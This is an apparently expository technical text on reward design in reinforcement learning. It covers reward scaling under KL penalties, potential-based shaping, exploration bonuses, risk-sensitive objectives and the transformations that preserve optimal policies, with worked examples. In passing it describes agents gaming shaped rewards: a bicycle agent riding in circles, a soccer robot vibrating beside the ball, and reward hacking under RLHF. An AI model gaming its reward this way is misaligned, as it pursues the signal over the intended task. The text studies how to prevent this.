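Subtracting the agent's own average reward can cause a worse error in the choice between the exit and the five-step route. An agent that takes the better route earns 3 over five steps, an average of 0.6 per step. Subtracting 0.6 from each reward gives the exit a return of 0.4 and the route a return of 0, so the agent switches to the exit. Its average reward then rises to 1, which changes the exit's return to 0 and the route's to −2, so the agent has even less reason to switch back.

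### When the objective includes a penalty

Positive scaling is harmless because k multiplies everything that the agent maximises. This is no longer true of a regularised objective, which adds a bonus for random behaviour or subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference policy. When developers train a language model with human feedback, the reference is typically the model as it was before this stage of training. For a prompt x and a response y, the objective is

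E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here β is the penalty weight, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses drawn from π. KL is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. For a fixed prompt, differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of each response, with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1. At the optimum,

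r(x, y) − β(log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y|x) gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, interpret this as a weighted geometric average of two distributions, namely the reference policy with weight 1 and a distribution proportional to exp(r) with weight 1/β. An entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour, is the special case with a uniform reference policy, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes.

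The reward enters the formula only through r/β, so tripling the rewards has the same effect as dividing β by three. If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's and β = 1, training multiplies the odds in its favour by e, or about 2.7. Tripling the rewards raises this factor to e³, or about 20. For two responses that were equally likely under the reference policy, the better one's probability rises from 73% to 95%. To keep the policy unchanged, the designer would have to triple β as well.

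The same thing happens in the running example. With a uniform reference policy over the three options and β = 1, the optimal probabilities are:

| Option | Mean reward | Probability | Probability with rewards doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 5 | 63% | 84% |
| Sure 4 | 4 | 23% | 11% |
| Gamble B | 3.5 | 14% | 4% |

Scaling can also reverse the ranking of two policies. Choosing uniformly at random earns 4.17 on average and incurs no penalty. Always taking gamble A earns 5 on average but incurs a penalty of log 3, or about 1.10, so it scores 3.90. With doubled rewards, always taking A scores 8.90, while choosing at random scores 8.33.

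The agent's risk attitude hasn't changed in either case. The probability of choosing each option still depends only on its mean reward, so replacing gamble A with a sure 5 would make no difference. Scaling changes how strongly the agent favours options with higher means.

As the reward scale grows, the penalty matters less. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes, equivalently, that the objective approaches the ordinary one as 1/β becomes large. As the scale shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the reference policy. At exactly zero, the reference policy is the only optimum, whereas without regularisation all policies would be optimal.

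Developers can unintentionally multiply the rewards by periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one. If each round of training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r/β). After k rounds, the policy is optimal for a penalty weight of β/k, or equivalently for rewards multiplied by k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives this result and tests it. Resetting the reference and lowering β have the same optimum in theory, but training can approach it differently. In the tests, the equivalence held for the score from the reward model, a network trained to predict human judgements. But resetting the reference led to a significantly higher true reward (the quantity the reward model is meant to estimate) than lowering β did.

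### Policies that respond gradually to rewards

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of the result for environments with many steps. They study two kinds of policy that favor better actions without always choosing the best. A Boltzmann-rational policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(A(s, a)/β), where A(s, a) is the action's advantage under the optimal policy. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) A maximum causal entropy policy has a similar form, but its action values include a bonus for the randomness of later choices.

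According to their theorem, two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by potential-based shaping and redistribution over next states, and the same is true of maximum causal entropy policies. Redistribution leaves the expected reward of each action unchanged. Shaping changes the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the change cancels when we normalise the probabilities. Scaling changes the gaps between action values, so it changes the policy unless all the gaps are zero.

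Skalse and Abate show that such sensitivity is hard to avoid. Suppose a rule assigns a policy to every reward function, the policy varies continuously with the rewards, and positive scaling never changes it. If any reward function is multiplied by smaller and smaller positive numbers, the policy stays the same while the rewards approach zero, so by continuity it must equal the policy for rewards of exactly zero. The rule therefore assigns the same policy to every reward function. This argument does not apply to ordinary optimal policies because they are discontinuous and can reverse completely between εR and −εR, however small ε is.

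Scaling also matters when inferring rewards from behaviour. If an observer assumes the wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational agent, the inferred rewards are off by a positive factor. This factor doesn't affect how policies rank by expected return, but it can change the policy learned by training on the inferred rewards with a fixed-weight penalty.

### Shifts that depend only on the prompt

Even under a penalty, the optimal policy stays the same if we add to the reward a number b(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response. This multiplies every numerator in the optimal policy by exp(b(x)/β). It also multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, because Z(x) is the sum of those numerators, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) writes it, so the factors cancel. The ranking of all policies doesn't change either, because every policy's score rises by the same amount,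 the average of b(x) over prompts.

The constant can differ between prompts, so a designer can add 5 to the rewards for one prompt and subtract 20 from those for another. This works only if the model can't influence which prompts it receives. In a conversation, where an answer affects the user's next question, a model could gain reward by steering towards prompts with a high b(x).

Adding a constant for each token, the unit of text a language model generates at each step, changes the relative rewards of responses with different lengths. Adding 0.001 per token gives a response an extra 0.1 in reward over one that is 100 tokens shorter. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the longer response relative to the shorter one by e.

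Multiplying the rewards by a positive number that depends on the prompt is equivalent to dividing β by that number for that prompt. The penalty then restrains the model more on some prompts than on others. (GRPO, a widely used method for training language models, rescales rewards prompt by prompt when it divides by their standard deviation.)

### Different scales for different tasks

A single agent often has to learn several tasks, whose rewards may be on different scales. Suppose the objective is the sum of the expected returns from two tasks, J₁(π) + J₂(π). Multiplying the second task's rewards by a positive k changes the objective to J₁(π) + kJ₂(π). The ranking of policies within each task stays the same, but the second task's weight in the total changes.

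If the agent can recognise the tasks and learn a separate policy for each, the weights don't affect which policies are optimal. They matter when the agent must compromise between tasks, perhaps because it can't tell them apart or its network is too small. Suppose one shared policy earns 10 on the first task and 4 on the second, while another earns 6 and 7. The first policy has the higher total, 14 against 13. Doubling the second task's rewards changes the totals to 18 and 20, which makes the second policy better.

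Reward scales can also drift during training. If the same positive factor applies to all rewards at any given moment, the optimal policy never changes, but the agent's value estimates may be out of date. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or move to a state it has learned is worth 1.5. If all rewards double, the immediate reward becomes 2 while the estimate is still 1.5, so the agent takes the immediate reward until its estimate rises above 2. Methods such as PopArt rescale the agent's learning targets as the size of the rewards changes.

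A drift that restarts with each episode does change the optimal policy, because it weights later rewards more heavily than earlier ones, or the reverse. If the scale grows by 20% per step, the effective discount factor is 1.2γ. At the fork described earlier, where right is better exactly when γ exceeds 0.5, an agent with γ = 0.45 should go left. With the growing scale, its effective discount factor is 0.54, so it should go right.

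## Potential-based shaping

Many tasks give a reward only at the end, such as when a robot reaches its goal. An agent that starts by acting at random may rarely get that far, so designers often add smaller rewards for signs of progress, which is called reward shaping. These rewards vary from step to step and can lead the agent away from the task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to add them without changing the optimal policies.

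### Bonuses that an agent can collect in circles

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a quotation in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's 2016 slides on the 1999 paper. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, retell another case from the 1999 paper, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

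Klassen illustrates the problem with four squares in a row, followed by a goal at the right-hand end. Each move earns a reward of −1, except the final move into the goal, which earns 100. Without discounting, going straight from the first square to the goal gives a return of 97. If 3 is added to the reward for each move to the right between squares, that move earns 2 while a move to the left still earns −1, so the agent gains 1 from every round trip between two neighbouring squares. Going straight to the goal now gives a return of 106, but one round trip on the way raises this to 107, and a hundred raise it to 206.

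The designer can fix this by subtracting the bonus when the agent moves away from the goal. The designer assigns the values 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the squares and 9 to the goal, then adds to each move's reward the value where the move ends minus the value where it starts. A move to the right still has a reward of 2, but a move to the left now has a reward of −4. A round trip therefore totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

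### The theorem and why it works

A potential function Φ assigns a number to every state. Potential-based shaping adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from a state s to a state s′. Ng and colleagues proved that this preserves the set of optimal policies for any potentials, rewards and transition probabilities. They also proved the converse, that no other additive term is safe in every environment.

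To see why shaping is harmless, add up the extra rewards over three steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Over T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. If the task ends, the designer can remove this term by giving every end state a potential of zero. Shaping then changes the return by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

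The same sum applies from any later state, so for every policy

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s),

where Q′ and V′ are the values with shaping. All actions in a state lose the same amount, so the best action stays the best, and the advantages don't change at all. The expected return J of every policy falls by the average potential of the starting states, so the ranking of all policies is also unchanged.

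Klassen presents a proof that uses the Bellman equation instead. The optimal action values satisfy Q\*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)], where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the average, gives

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

Q\* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation for the shaped rewards. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q\* − Φ is the optimal action-value function under shaping.

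For example, an agent moves along a row of three squares, with γ = 0.9. An exit to the left of square 1 gives a reward of 5, a goal to the right of square 3 gives 10, and reaching either ends the episode. All other moves give 0. The table shows the value of each move, with and without shaping, if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

| Square | Potential | Left | Right | Left, shaped | Right, shaped |
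|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 8.1 | 3 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.29 | 9 | 2.29 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 2 |

With shaping, the reward is 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 for the move from square 1 to square 2, 2.2 for the next move right, and 10 − 8 = 2 for the move into the goal. The discounted total is 2.5 + 1.98 + 1.62 = 6.1, which is the original 8.1 minus the potential of square 1.

A loop can earn positive shaping reward if the potentials are negative, but the agent gains nothing overall. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent is in a state with potential −10, where ending the episode immediately earns a shaping reward of 10. If the agent first makes a two-step loop back to the same state, the loop earns 1.9 and the delay reduces the final 10 to 8.1, so the total is still 10.

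The theorem allows any potential, but some help the agent more than others. If Φ is the optimal value function, the average shaped reward of an action equals its advantage under the optimal policy. In the corridor, the potentials would be 8.1, 9 and 10. Every move to the right would then have a shaped reward of 0 and every move to the left a negative one, so the agent could choose correctly by looking one step ahead.

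Designers rarely know the optimal values but can estimate them. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent crossed a square grid and received a reward of −1 per step. Each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise took the agent in a random direction. Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential, because an agent heading for the goal advances roughly 0.8 squares per step. They also tried half that potential, and reported that potentials of this kind can substantially reduce learning time.

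### Why no other additive term is always safe

The converse assumes that the designer chooses the additive term F first and that F must then preserve optimal policies for all transition probabilities and rewards. Multiplying the rewards by k is not a counterexample, because the term it adds, (k − 1)R, depends on the rewards.

We can prove the converse by building, for any F that is not potential-based, an environment in which F changes the optimal policy. For example, suppose F gives one action a bonus of 1 and another a bonus of 0 for the same move from s to s′. If both actions always lead from s to s′ and the original reward is 0.5 higher for the action with no bonus, that action is better under the original reward but worse once F is added. An F that preserves optimal policies in every environment can therefore depend only on s and s′.

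Now let e be an end state, and define Φ(s) = −F(s, e) and Φ(e) = 0. Suppose an agent in s can go straight to e or go there through s′. The bonuses on the two routes are

- F(s, e) = −Φ(s) on the direct route,
- F(s, s′) + γF(s′, e) = F(s, s′) − γΦ(s′) on the route through s′.

If these differ, we can choose the original rewards so that the route with the smaller bonus is better by half the difference. The bonuses then reverse the agent's choice. For F to be safe, the two totals must be equal, which gives F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). (If s′ is s itself, the same argument compares staying there forever with leaving.)

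The converse still allows a bonus that is not potential-based to leave the optimal policy unchanged in a particular environment. For instance, adding 0.4 to the average reward of gamble B raises it to 3.9, but gamble A is still the best choice. Skalse and colleagues go beyond the 1999 result by characterising all the transformations that preserve the optimal policies.

### End states, discounting and time limits

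A nonzero potential on an end state can change the optimal policy, because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) then depends on where and when the episode ends. In the corridor, suppose the designer gives the exit a potential of 4 and leaves the goal at 0. Taking the exit from square 1 earns an extra 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which raises its shaped value to 6.6, more than the 6.1 for the route to the goal.

Using the same potential for both end states doesn't always solve the problem, because the agent reaches the exit sooner and so its potential is discounted less. If both have a potential of 20, the exit is worth 21 and the route to the goal is worth 20.68. Without discounting, a shared potential is harmless because it adds the same amount to every episode. This is why the goal in Klassen's row of squares could have a potential of 9.

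*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) fixes the problem by setting the potential to zero at the final step, whichever state the agent ends in. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) warns that designers who learn the potential from data must impose this condition explicitly, because learning may not produce it.

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step, as described earlier, makes the same error. If every state has the potential Φ = −c/(1 − γ), then γΦ − Φ = c. Proper shaping would set the potential of the end state to zero, so the final step would add c/(1 − γ) instead of c. With c = −1 and γ = 0.9, the shaping reward is −1 at each step except the last, where it is −10. Its discounted total is then −10 for an episode of any length. Adding only −1 on the last step omits most of this final penalty, which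 gives the agent a reason to finish early.

The shaping must also use the same discount factor as the return. If a designer adds the undiscounted difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the agent discounts future rewards by γ = 0.9, the potentials of intermediate states no longer cancel. In effect, the agent receives (1 − γ)Φ(s) each time it enters a state s, which rewards it for spending time in states with high potentials.

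With large potentials, this can outweigh the task reward. Suppose the potentials in the corridor are 20, 50 and 80. An agent in square 2 that moves back and forth between squares 2 and 3 receives 30, −30, 30 and so on, for a discounted total of 30/1.9, or about 15.8. Going to the goal is worth 30 + 0.9 × (10 − 80) = −33, so the agent prefers to go back and forth forever. With the correct discount factor, no potentials could have this effect, however large.

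The final potential should also be set to zero when a time limit ends the episode. Suppose the task allows only two moves and the agent starts in square 1. It cannot reach the goal in time, so it should take the exit for 5. If the designer keeps the original potentials of 2, 5 and 8 even when time runs out, moving right twice scores 0.81 × 8 − 2 = 4.48 and the exit scores 3, so the agent moves right and earns nothing from the task.

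If the time limit is only a convenience for training and the real task would continue, the algorithm should estimate the value of the state where the episode stopped and include it in the return. With shaping, this value is V(s) − Φ(s), which cancels the leftover potential, so the designer should keep the potential of the last state.

### Shaping as a choice of initial values

Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but can affect how quickly an agent finds it. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) shows that for agents that store a separate value for each state and action, shaping has the same effect as changing the initial estimates of those values.

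Q-learning adjusts its estimate after each move by a fraction α of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

One learner starts with estimates of 0 and receives shaping. Another starts with an estimate of Φ(s) for every action in each state s and receives no shaping. In the corridor, with α = 0.5, both first move right from square 1. The shaped learner's error is the shaping reward of 2.5, so its estimate rises from 0 to 1.25. The other learner's error is 0.9 × 5 − 2, which is also 2.5, so its estimate rises from 2 to 3.25. The estimates still differ by 2, the potential of square 1.

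At every later update, too, the higher initial estimates add the shaping reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), to the error. By induction, both learners make the same updates whenever they have the same experiences. Their estimates differ by the same amount for all actions in a state, so both learners choose actions the same way under any rule that depends only on the differences between those actions' estimates. Wiewiora notes that this covers most common rules, including picking the action with the highest estimate, and suggests that designers could set the initial estimates and omit the shaping.

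This also explains why subtracting a constant from every reward in an endless task makes an agent explore more, since the subtraction is equivalent to shaping with the same positive potential in every state. A poor choice of potential can slow learning. Wiewiora warns that if the initial estimates are too low, the time to find a goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, sufficiently high estimates keep this growth polynomial.

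The equivalence is less reliable for neural networks, where an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 finding by Müller and Kudenko that adding a constant to the potential improved shaping in deep reinforcement learning, although in theory this change only shifts the return by a constant.

### Potentials that depend on actions or change over time

Advice often concerns actions as well as states. In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the potential to include the action, so that the shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action. The terms still cancel along a path, but the action values shift by −Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions. In square 1, for instance, potentials of 0 for left and 4 for right would change the values from 5 and 8.1 to 5 and 4.1, so left would have the higher value. The agent must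 therefore add the potentials back before it chooses an action.

Potentials can also change during training, perhaps because the designer learns more about the task. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the optimal policies stay the same if each step adds γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s) to the reward, where t + 1 is the time at which the agent arrives in s′. The potentials cancel because the agent loses the same potential on leaving a state that it gained on arriving.

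Bahrpeyma points out that this can fail when an algorithm stores past moves and learns from them again. Suppose the potential of square 2 was 5 when the agent passed through and has since risen to 9. If the algorithm updates only the arrival term of the stored move from square 1, that move earns 0.9 × 9 − 2 = 6.1 instead of 2.5, while the stored move out of square 2 still subtracts only 5. Updating both terms of every stored move restores ordinary shaping with the current potential. The learner's target then shifts whenever the potential changes, and the theorem does not guarantee stable learning.

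In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any advice into shaping. Their method learns a potential for each state and action during training, so that the shaping reward gradually approaches the reward the adviser would give. They claimed that if the potential starts at zero, the agent can choose the action with the highest shaped value without adding the potential back.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) shows that the proof contains an error. At time t, the action values shift by −Φₜ(s, a), which uses the current potential. The initial potential gives the correct shift only for the first action. Once the learned potential has settled, the agent effectively receives the advice as an ordinary bonus, so bad advice can change which policy is optimal.

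The test used a deterministic two-by-two grid, where reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and an adviser gave a reward of 1 for each move away from it. The discount factor was 0.3. Finishing from a square next to the goal is worth 1, while moving away and back forever would yield about 1.10 from the advice. In averages over 50 runs, the agent failed to converge to the optimal policy, even when it began with more random exploration. Adding the current potential back before each choice fixed this failure, but the agent then learned more slowly with good advice than with none. The potentials became more negative as good advice accumulated, so the correction discouraged the actions the adviser recommended.

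Behboudian and colleagues proposed policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which keeps the advice out of the reward. The agent learns one set of values from the task and another from the advice. It uses both to choose actions, but the weight on the advice falls steadily to zero, after which only the task values guide its choices. On a 20 by 20 grid and in a pole-balancing task, the agent found the optimal policy despite bad advice, and with good advice it learned faster than an unaided agent. However, the researchers tuned how quickly the advice faded. On the grid, it lasted 5 episodes when the advice was bad and 50 when it was good. A designer who didn't know the quality of the advice could not choose so well.

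### Bonuses for exploration

Intrinsic motivation rewards an agent for exploring, for example by adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. These bonuses can distract the agent, as the bicycle bonus did. In the "noisy TV" problem, the agent stays in front of a screen of random images because it can never learn to predict them. The bonuses can also make an agent appear risk-seeking. Agents playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* have sought out danger after exhausting the easier bonuses, because doing so earned them more bonus reward.

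Forbes and colleagues (2024) convert such bonuses into potential-based shaping. Their method gives the agent bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts them all, adjusted for discounting, so that the total is zero. The amount to be subtracted for past bonuses does not depend on what the agent does next, and each new bonus will be cancelled later. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on actions the agent takes after receiving it.

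A variant also subtracts the average bonus from every step, so that the agent doesn't learn to associate the end of an episode with a large penalty. The last step adds back the subtracted amounts, which avoids the harm that subtracting an average reward can cause when episodes end. A more general method, generalized reward matching, lets the designer choose when to take back each bonus. In tests on two small environments, these methods prevented the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes sped up training.

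Waiting until the end is impractical in long episodes, because the later the repayment, the larger it must be to offset the original bonus. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps takes a penalty of about 23,000. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, encountered this problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are extremely sparse. They compared several corrections with an uncorrected bonus for states on which a prediction network makes large errors:

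- Repayment at the end of the episode never earned any reward from the game, though they ran each version only once.
- Repayment after one step, with 10 runs per version, did significantly worse than the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031 for the two versions).
- PIES, with 20 runs, did well at first but declined as the bonus faded to zero halfway through training. Its difference from the uncorrected bonus narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059).

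Their own method changes a bonus only when it would distort the agent's choice. It uses the agent's value estimates to check whether an action is worse for the task than the current policy. If so, the method lowers the bonus just enough to keep the action worse overall. If not, it raises the bonus where necessary. All three versions did significantly better than PIES, and one that phased in the correction also beat the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038). The evidence for that improvement is modest because it comes from one game and is one of several comparisons. The guarantee assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training doesn't settle on a policy that changing one action would clearly improve.

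The corrected bonuses need not be potential-based. This is consistent with the 1999 converse because the correction depends on the action values, which depend on the rewards and transition probabilities of the particular environment. The correction preserves the set of optimal policies but can change the ranking of the other policies.

Another approach treats the agent's entire history of learning as its state. Bahrpeyma reports that Lidayan and colleagues proved in 2025 that a bonus preserves the best learning strategy across a range of possible tasks if and only if it is potential-based, with the potential defined on these histories. None of these guarantees implies that a bonus will speed up learning. That depends on how informative the bonus is and how the algorithm uses it.

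### What shaping does to risk

Shaping cancels within each episode, not only on average, so it shifts every possible return from a given start state by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). Whether this shift affects a risk-sensitive agent depends on the agent's objective.

Some objectives shift by the same constant that is added to the return. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) calls this property translation invariance and writes it as R(X + c) = R(X) + c, where R is a measure of risk and c a constant. The mean has this property, as do quantiles such as the median and conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. These objectives therefore rank policies in the same order with and without shaping.

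Shaping also preserves the ranking of policies under exponential utility, which scores a policy by −E[exp(−λG)] for some positive λ, because shaping multiplies every score by the same positive number, exp(λΦ(s₀)).

The square root behaves differently. Suppose an agent in a state with potential −20 chooses between gamble A and the sure 4, and the episode then ends. Shaping adds 20 to every return, so the gamble gives 30 or 20 and the sure option gives 24. The table shows the CVaR and the certainty equivalents under the other objectives.

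| Objective | Gamble A | Sure 4 | Gamble A, shaped | Sure 4, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 4 | 25 | 24 |
| CVaR, worst half | 0 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Exponential utility, λ = 0.2 | 2.83 | 4 | 22.83 | 24 |
| Square root | 2.5 | 4 | 24.75 | 24 |

With the square root, a potential below −2.25 makes the agent accept the gamble it would otherwise refuse. At −2.25, the gamble returns 12.25 or 2.25, whose square roots, 3.5 and 1.5, average 2.5. The sure option returns 6.25, whose square root is also 2.5. With the logarithm, the switch happens at a potential of −8. A positive potential would make the losing return negative, where neither function is defined.

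The Arrow–Pratt measure of risk aversion explains the difference. For square-root utility it is 1/(2x), so adding a positive constant to every return makes the agent less risk-averse. For exponential utility it equals λ at every outcome. Linear and exponential functions are the only smooth utility functions for which this measure is constant, so they are the only ones whose rankings never change when all returns shift by the same amount. A designer using another utility function can add Φ(s₀) back to the shaped return before applying that function.

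If episodes begin in different states, the shift can vary between them. This does not change how policies rank by expected return, because every policy faces the same distribution of starting states, but it can change how they rank under a risk measure that covers all episodes together. Suppose half the episodes start in a state where the return is always 3, and the other half start with a choice between gamble A and the sure 4. The agent maximises the average of the worst half of all outcomes. If it takes the sure 4, the worst half is all 3s. If it takes the gamble, the worst half is equal numbers of 0s and 3s, with an average of 1.5, so the agent prefers the sure 4.

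If the state with the choice has a potential of 20 and the other starting state has a potential of 0, the returns from the choice fall by 20, so those episodes always make up the worst half. The sure option now scores −16 and the gamble scores −15, the mean of −10 and −20. The agent takes the gamble, even though shaping has not changed which option has the better CVaR from that state alone. Exponential utility has a similar problem, because shaping gives episodes from starting states with high potentials more weight in the overall average. Giving every starting state the same potential avoids both problems, since all returns then move by the same amount.

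## The full set of transformations that keep the optimum or the ranking

Potential-based shaping is the only additive term that is safe for all rewards and transition probabilities. When the designer knows the environment, many more changes are safe, depending on what has to stay the same. Skalse and colleagues worked out most of the cases in the table below. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added the case for the ranking of all policies. The discount factor is fixed throughout.

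| What must stay the same | Changes that preserve it | Is the list complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies in one known environment | Optimality-preserving transformations | Yes |
| Optimal policies in every environment | Positive scaling, shaping | No |
| Ranking of all policies in one known environment | Positive scaling, shaping, redistribution over next states | Yes |
| Error-free ranking of episodes | Positive scaling, shaping with equal potentials at all start states | Not always |
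| Preferences over lotteries of episodes | Positive scaling, shaping with equal potentials at all start states | Yes |

Within a single environment, the designer can also freely change the rewards for moves that never happen.

### Moving reward between next states

Redistribution over next states raises the reward for some of an action's possible next states and lowers it for others, so that the action's expected reward stays the same. Suppose gamble A is a ticket that leads to a winning state with reward 10 or a losing state with reward 0, at even odds. If the designer changes both rewards to 5, the mean is still 5 and an expected-return maximiser still prefers the ticket to the sure 4, but the variance falls from 25 to 0. Rewards of −990 for winning and 1,000 for losing would also keep the mean at 5.

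Redistributions don't affect the agent's choices because the action value, Q(s, a) = E[R + γV(s′)], depends on the reward only through its average. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistributions are the only changes that leave every action value unchanged.

Redistribution can change the choices of an agent that isn't risk-neutral. An agent that averages square roots values the original ticket at 2.5 and the new one at 5, so it prefers the sure 4 to the original ticket but not to the new one. Its preference changes because the gamble has changed, while its risk attitude stays the same.

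Redistribution also fails when the transition probabilities change. If the chance of winning drops to 30%, the original ticket is worth 3 and the agent should take the sure 4. With the redistributed reward of 5 in both states, it still takes the ticket. The error in the ticket's value can be arbitrarily large. With rewards of −232.5 for winning and 242.5 for losing, the ticket has a mean of 5 at even odds but a mean of 100 when the chance of winning is 30%.

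Skalse and colleagues prove in general that, wherever the old and new transition probabilities differ, a redistribution under the old ones can give the actions any expected rewards under the new ones. This is a problem for learning rewards from behaviour, because an optimal policy depends on the rewards only through the action values. Observing the policy in one environment therefore can't rule out a reward function that is badly wrong in another.

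In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny difference in transition probabilities allows a learned reward function to be as wrong as possible in the new environment. The same is true of shaping when the discount factor changes slightly, unless actions have no effect on the next state. In 2023 they had presumed that if the assumed transition probabilities were nearly right, the resulting policies would be too.

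These worst cases can require extreme rewards, so limiting the size of the rewards can restore some protection. If the chance of winning falls only from 50% to 49%, the ticket's rewards must be −4,745 and 4,755 for its mean to be 100. If both rewards must lie between −10 and 20, the mean at 49% is between 4.7 and 5.3, so the agent still correctly prefers the ticket to the sure 4.

### Why nothing else preserves the whole ranking

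Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies alike in an environment exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, shaping and redistribution. We can see why using the idea behind the uniqueness proof for utility functions.

The expected return J(π) is a sum of the rewards, each weighted by how often the policy makes the corresponding move, with later moves discounted. J is therefore linear in these weights, just as expected utility is linear in probabilities. If two such linear functions rank all policies the same way, one is a positive affine transformation of the other, so J₂ = aJ₁ + b for some a > 0.

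Now consider the reward function D = R₂ − aR₁. Under D, every policy has the same expected return, b. If the agent can reach every state, every action must then be optimal everywhere, so

E[D(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] = V(s)

for every state and action, where V is the value function under D. The average of D is therefore V(s) − γE[V(s′)], which is the average of a shaping term with potential −V. Any remaining difference between D and that shaping term averages to zero for each action, which makes it a redistribution.

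The distribution over start states doesn't appear in this condition. If two reward functions rank policies the same way for one start distribution, they also do so for any other from which the agent can still reach every state.

### Keeping only the optimum

If only the optimal policies have to stay the same, the designer can give a reward of 0 for every optimal action and −1 for every other action. In the running example, gamble A then gets 0, while the sure 4 and gamble B both get −1. The agent still takes A, but it no longer prefers the sure 4 to B. Giving B a reward of −0.5 instead would reverse their order.

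Optimality-preserving transformations generalise this example. The designer chooses any number ψ(s) for each state, with 0 for end states, and then any new rewards R₂ for which

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly when the action was optimal under the old rewards. This makes ψ the solution of the Bellman equation for optimal values, so the same actions are optimal as before. Conversely, if a new reward function has the same optimal policies as the old one, its optimal values can serve as ψ. These are therefore all the changes that preserve the optimum.

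The earlier corridor shows how much freedom this gives the designer. With γ = 0.9, moving right is optimal in all three squares. If the designer chooses ψ values of 20, 0 and 50, the moves right must have rewards of 20, −45 and 50, and the moves left can have any rewards below 20, −18 and 50, respectively. The designer could give a reward of 19 for taking the exit and 49 for turning back just before the goal, and the agent should still go straight to the goal.

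Such rewards become unreliable once the best option disappears. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) describe a user who ranks three destinations A, B, C from best to worst, and an agent that has learned to rank them A, C, B. The agent goes to A when it can, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst destination. A designer who tests the reward function only by training an agent and watching what it does would miss this error.

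Skalse and Abate prove that, unless the environment has only one state and two actions, some reward functions have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

### Safe in every environment

Skalse and Abate give an example of a reward change other than positive scaling and shaping that also preserves the ranking of all policies in every environment.

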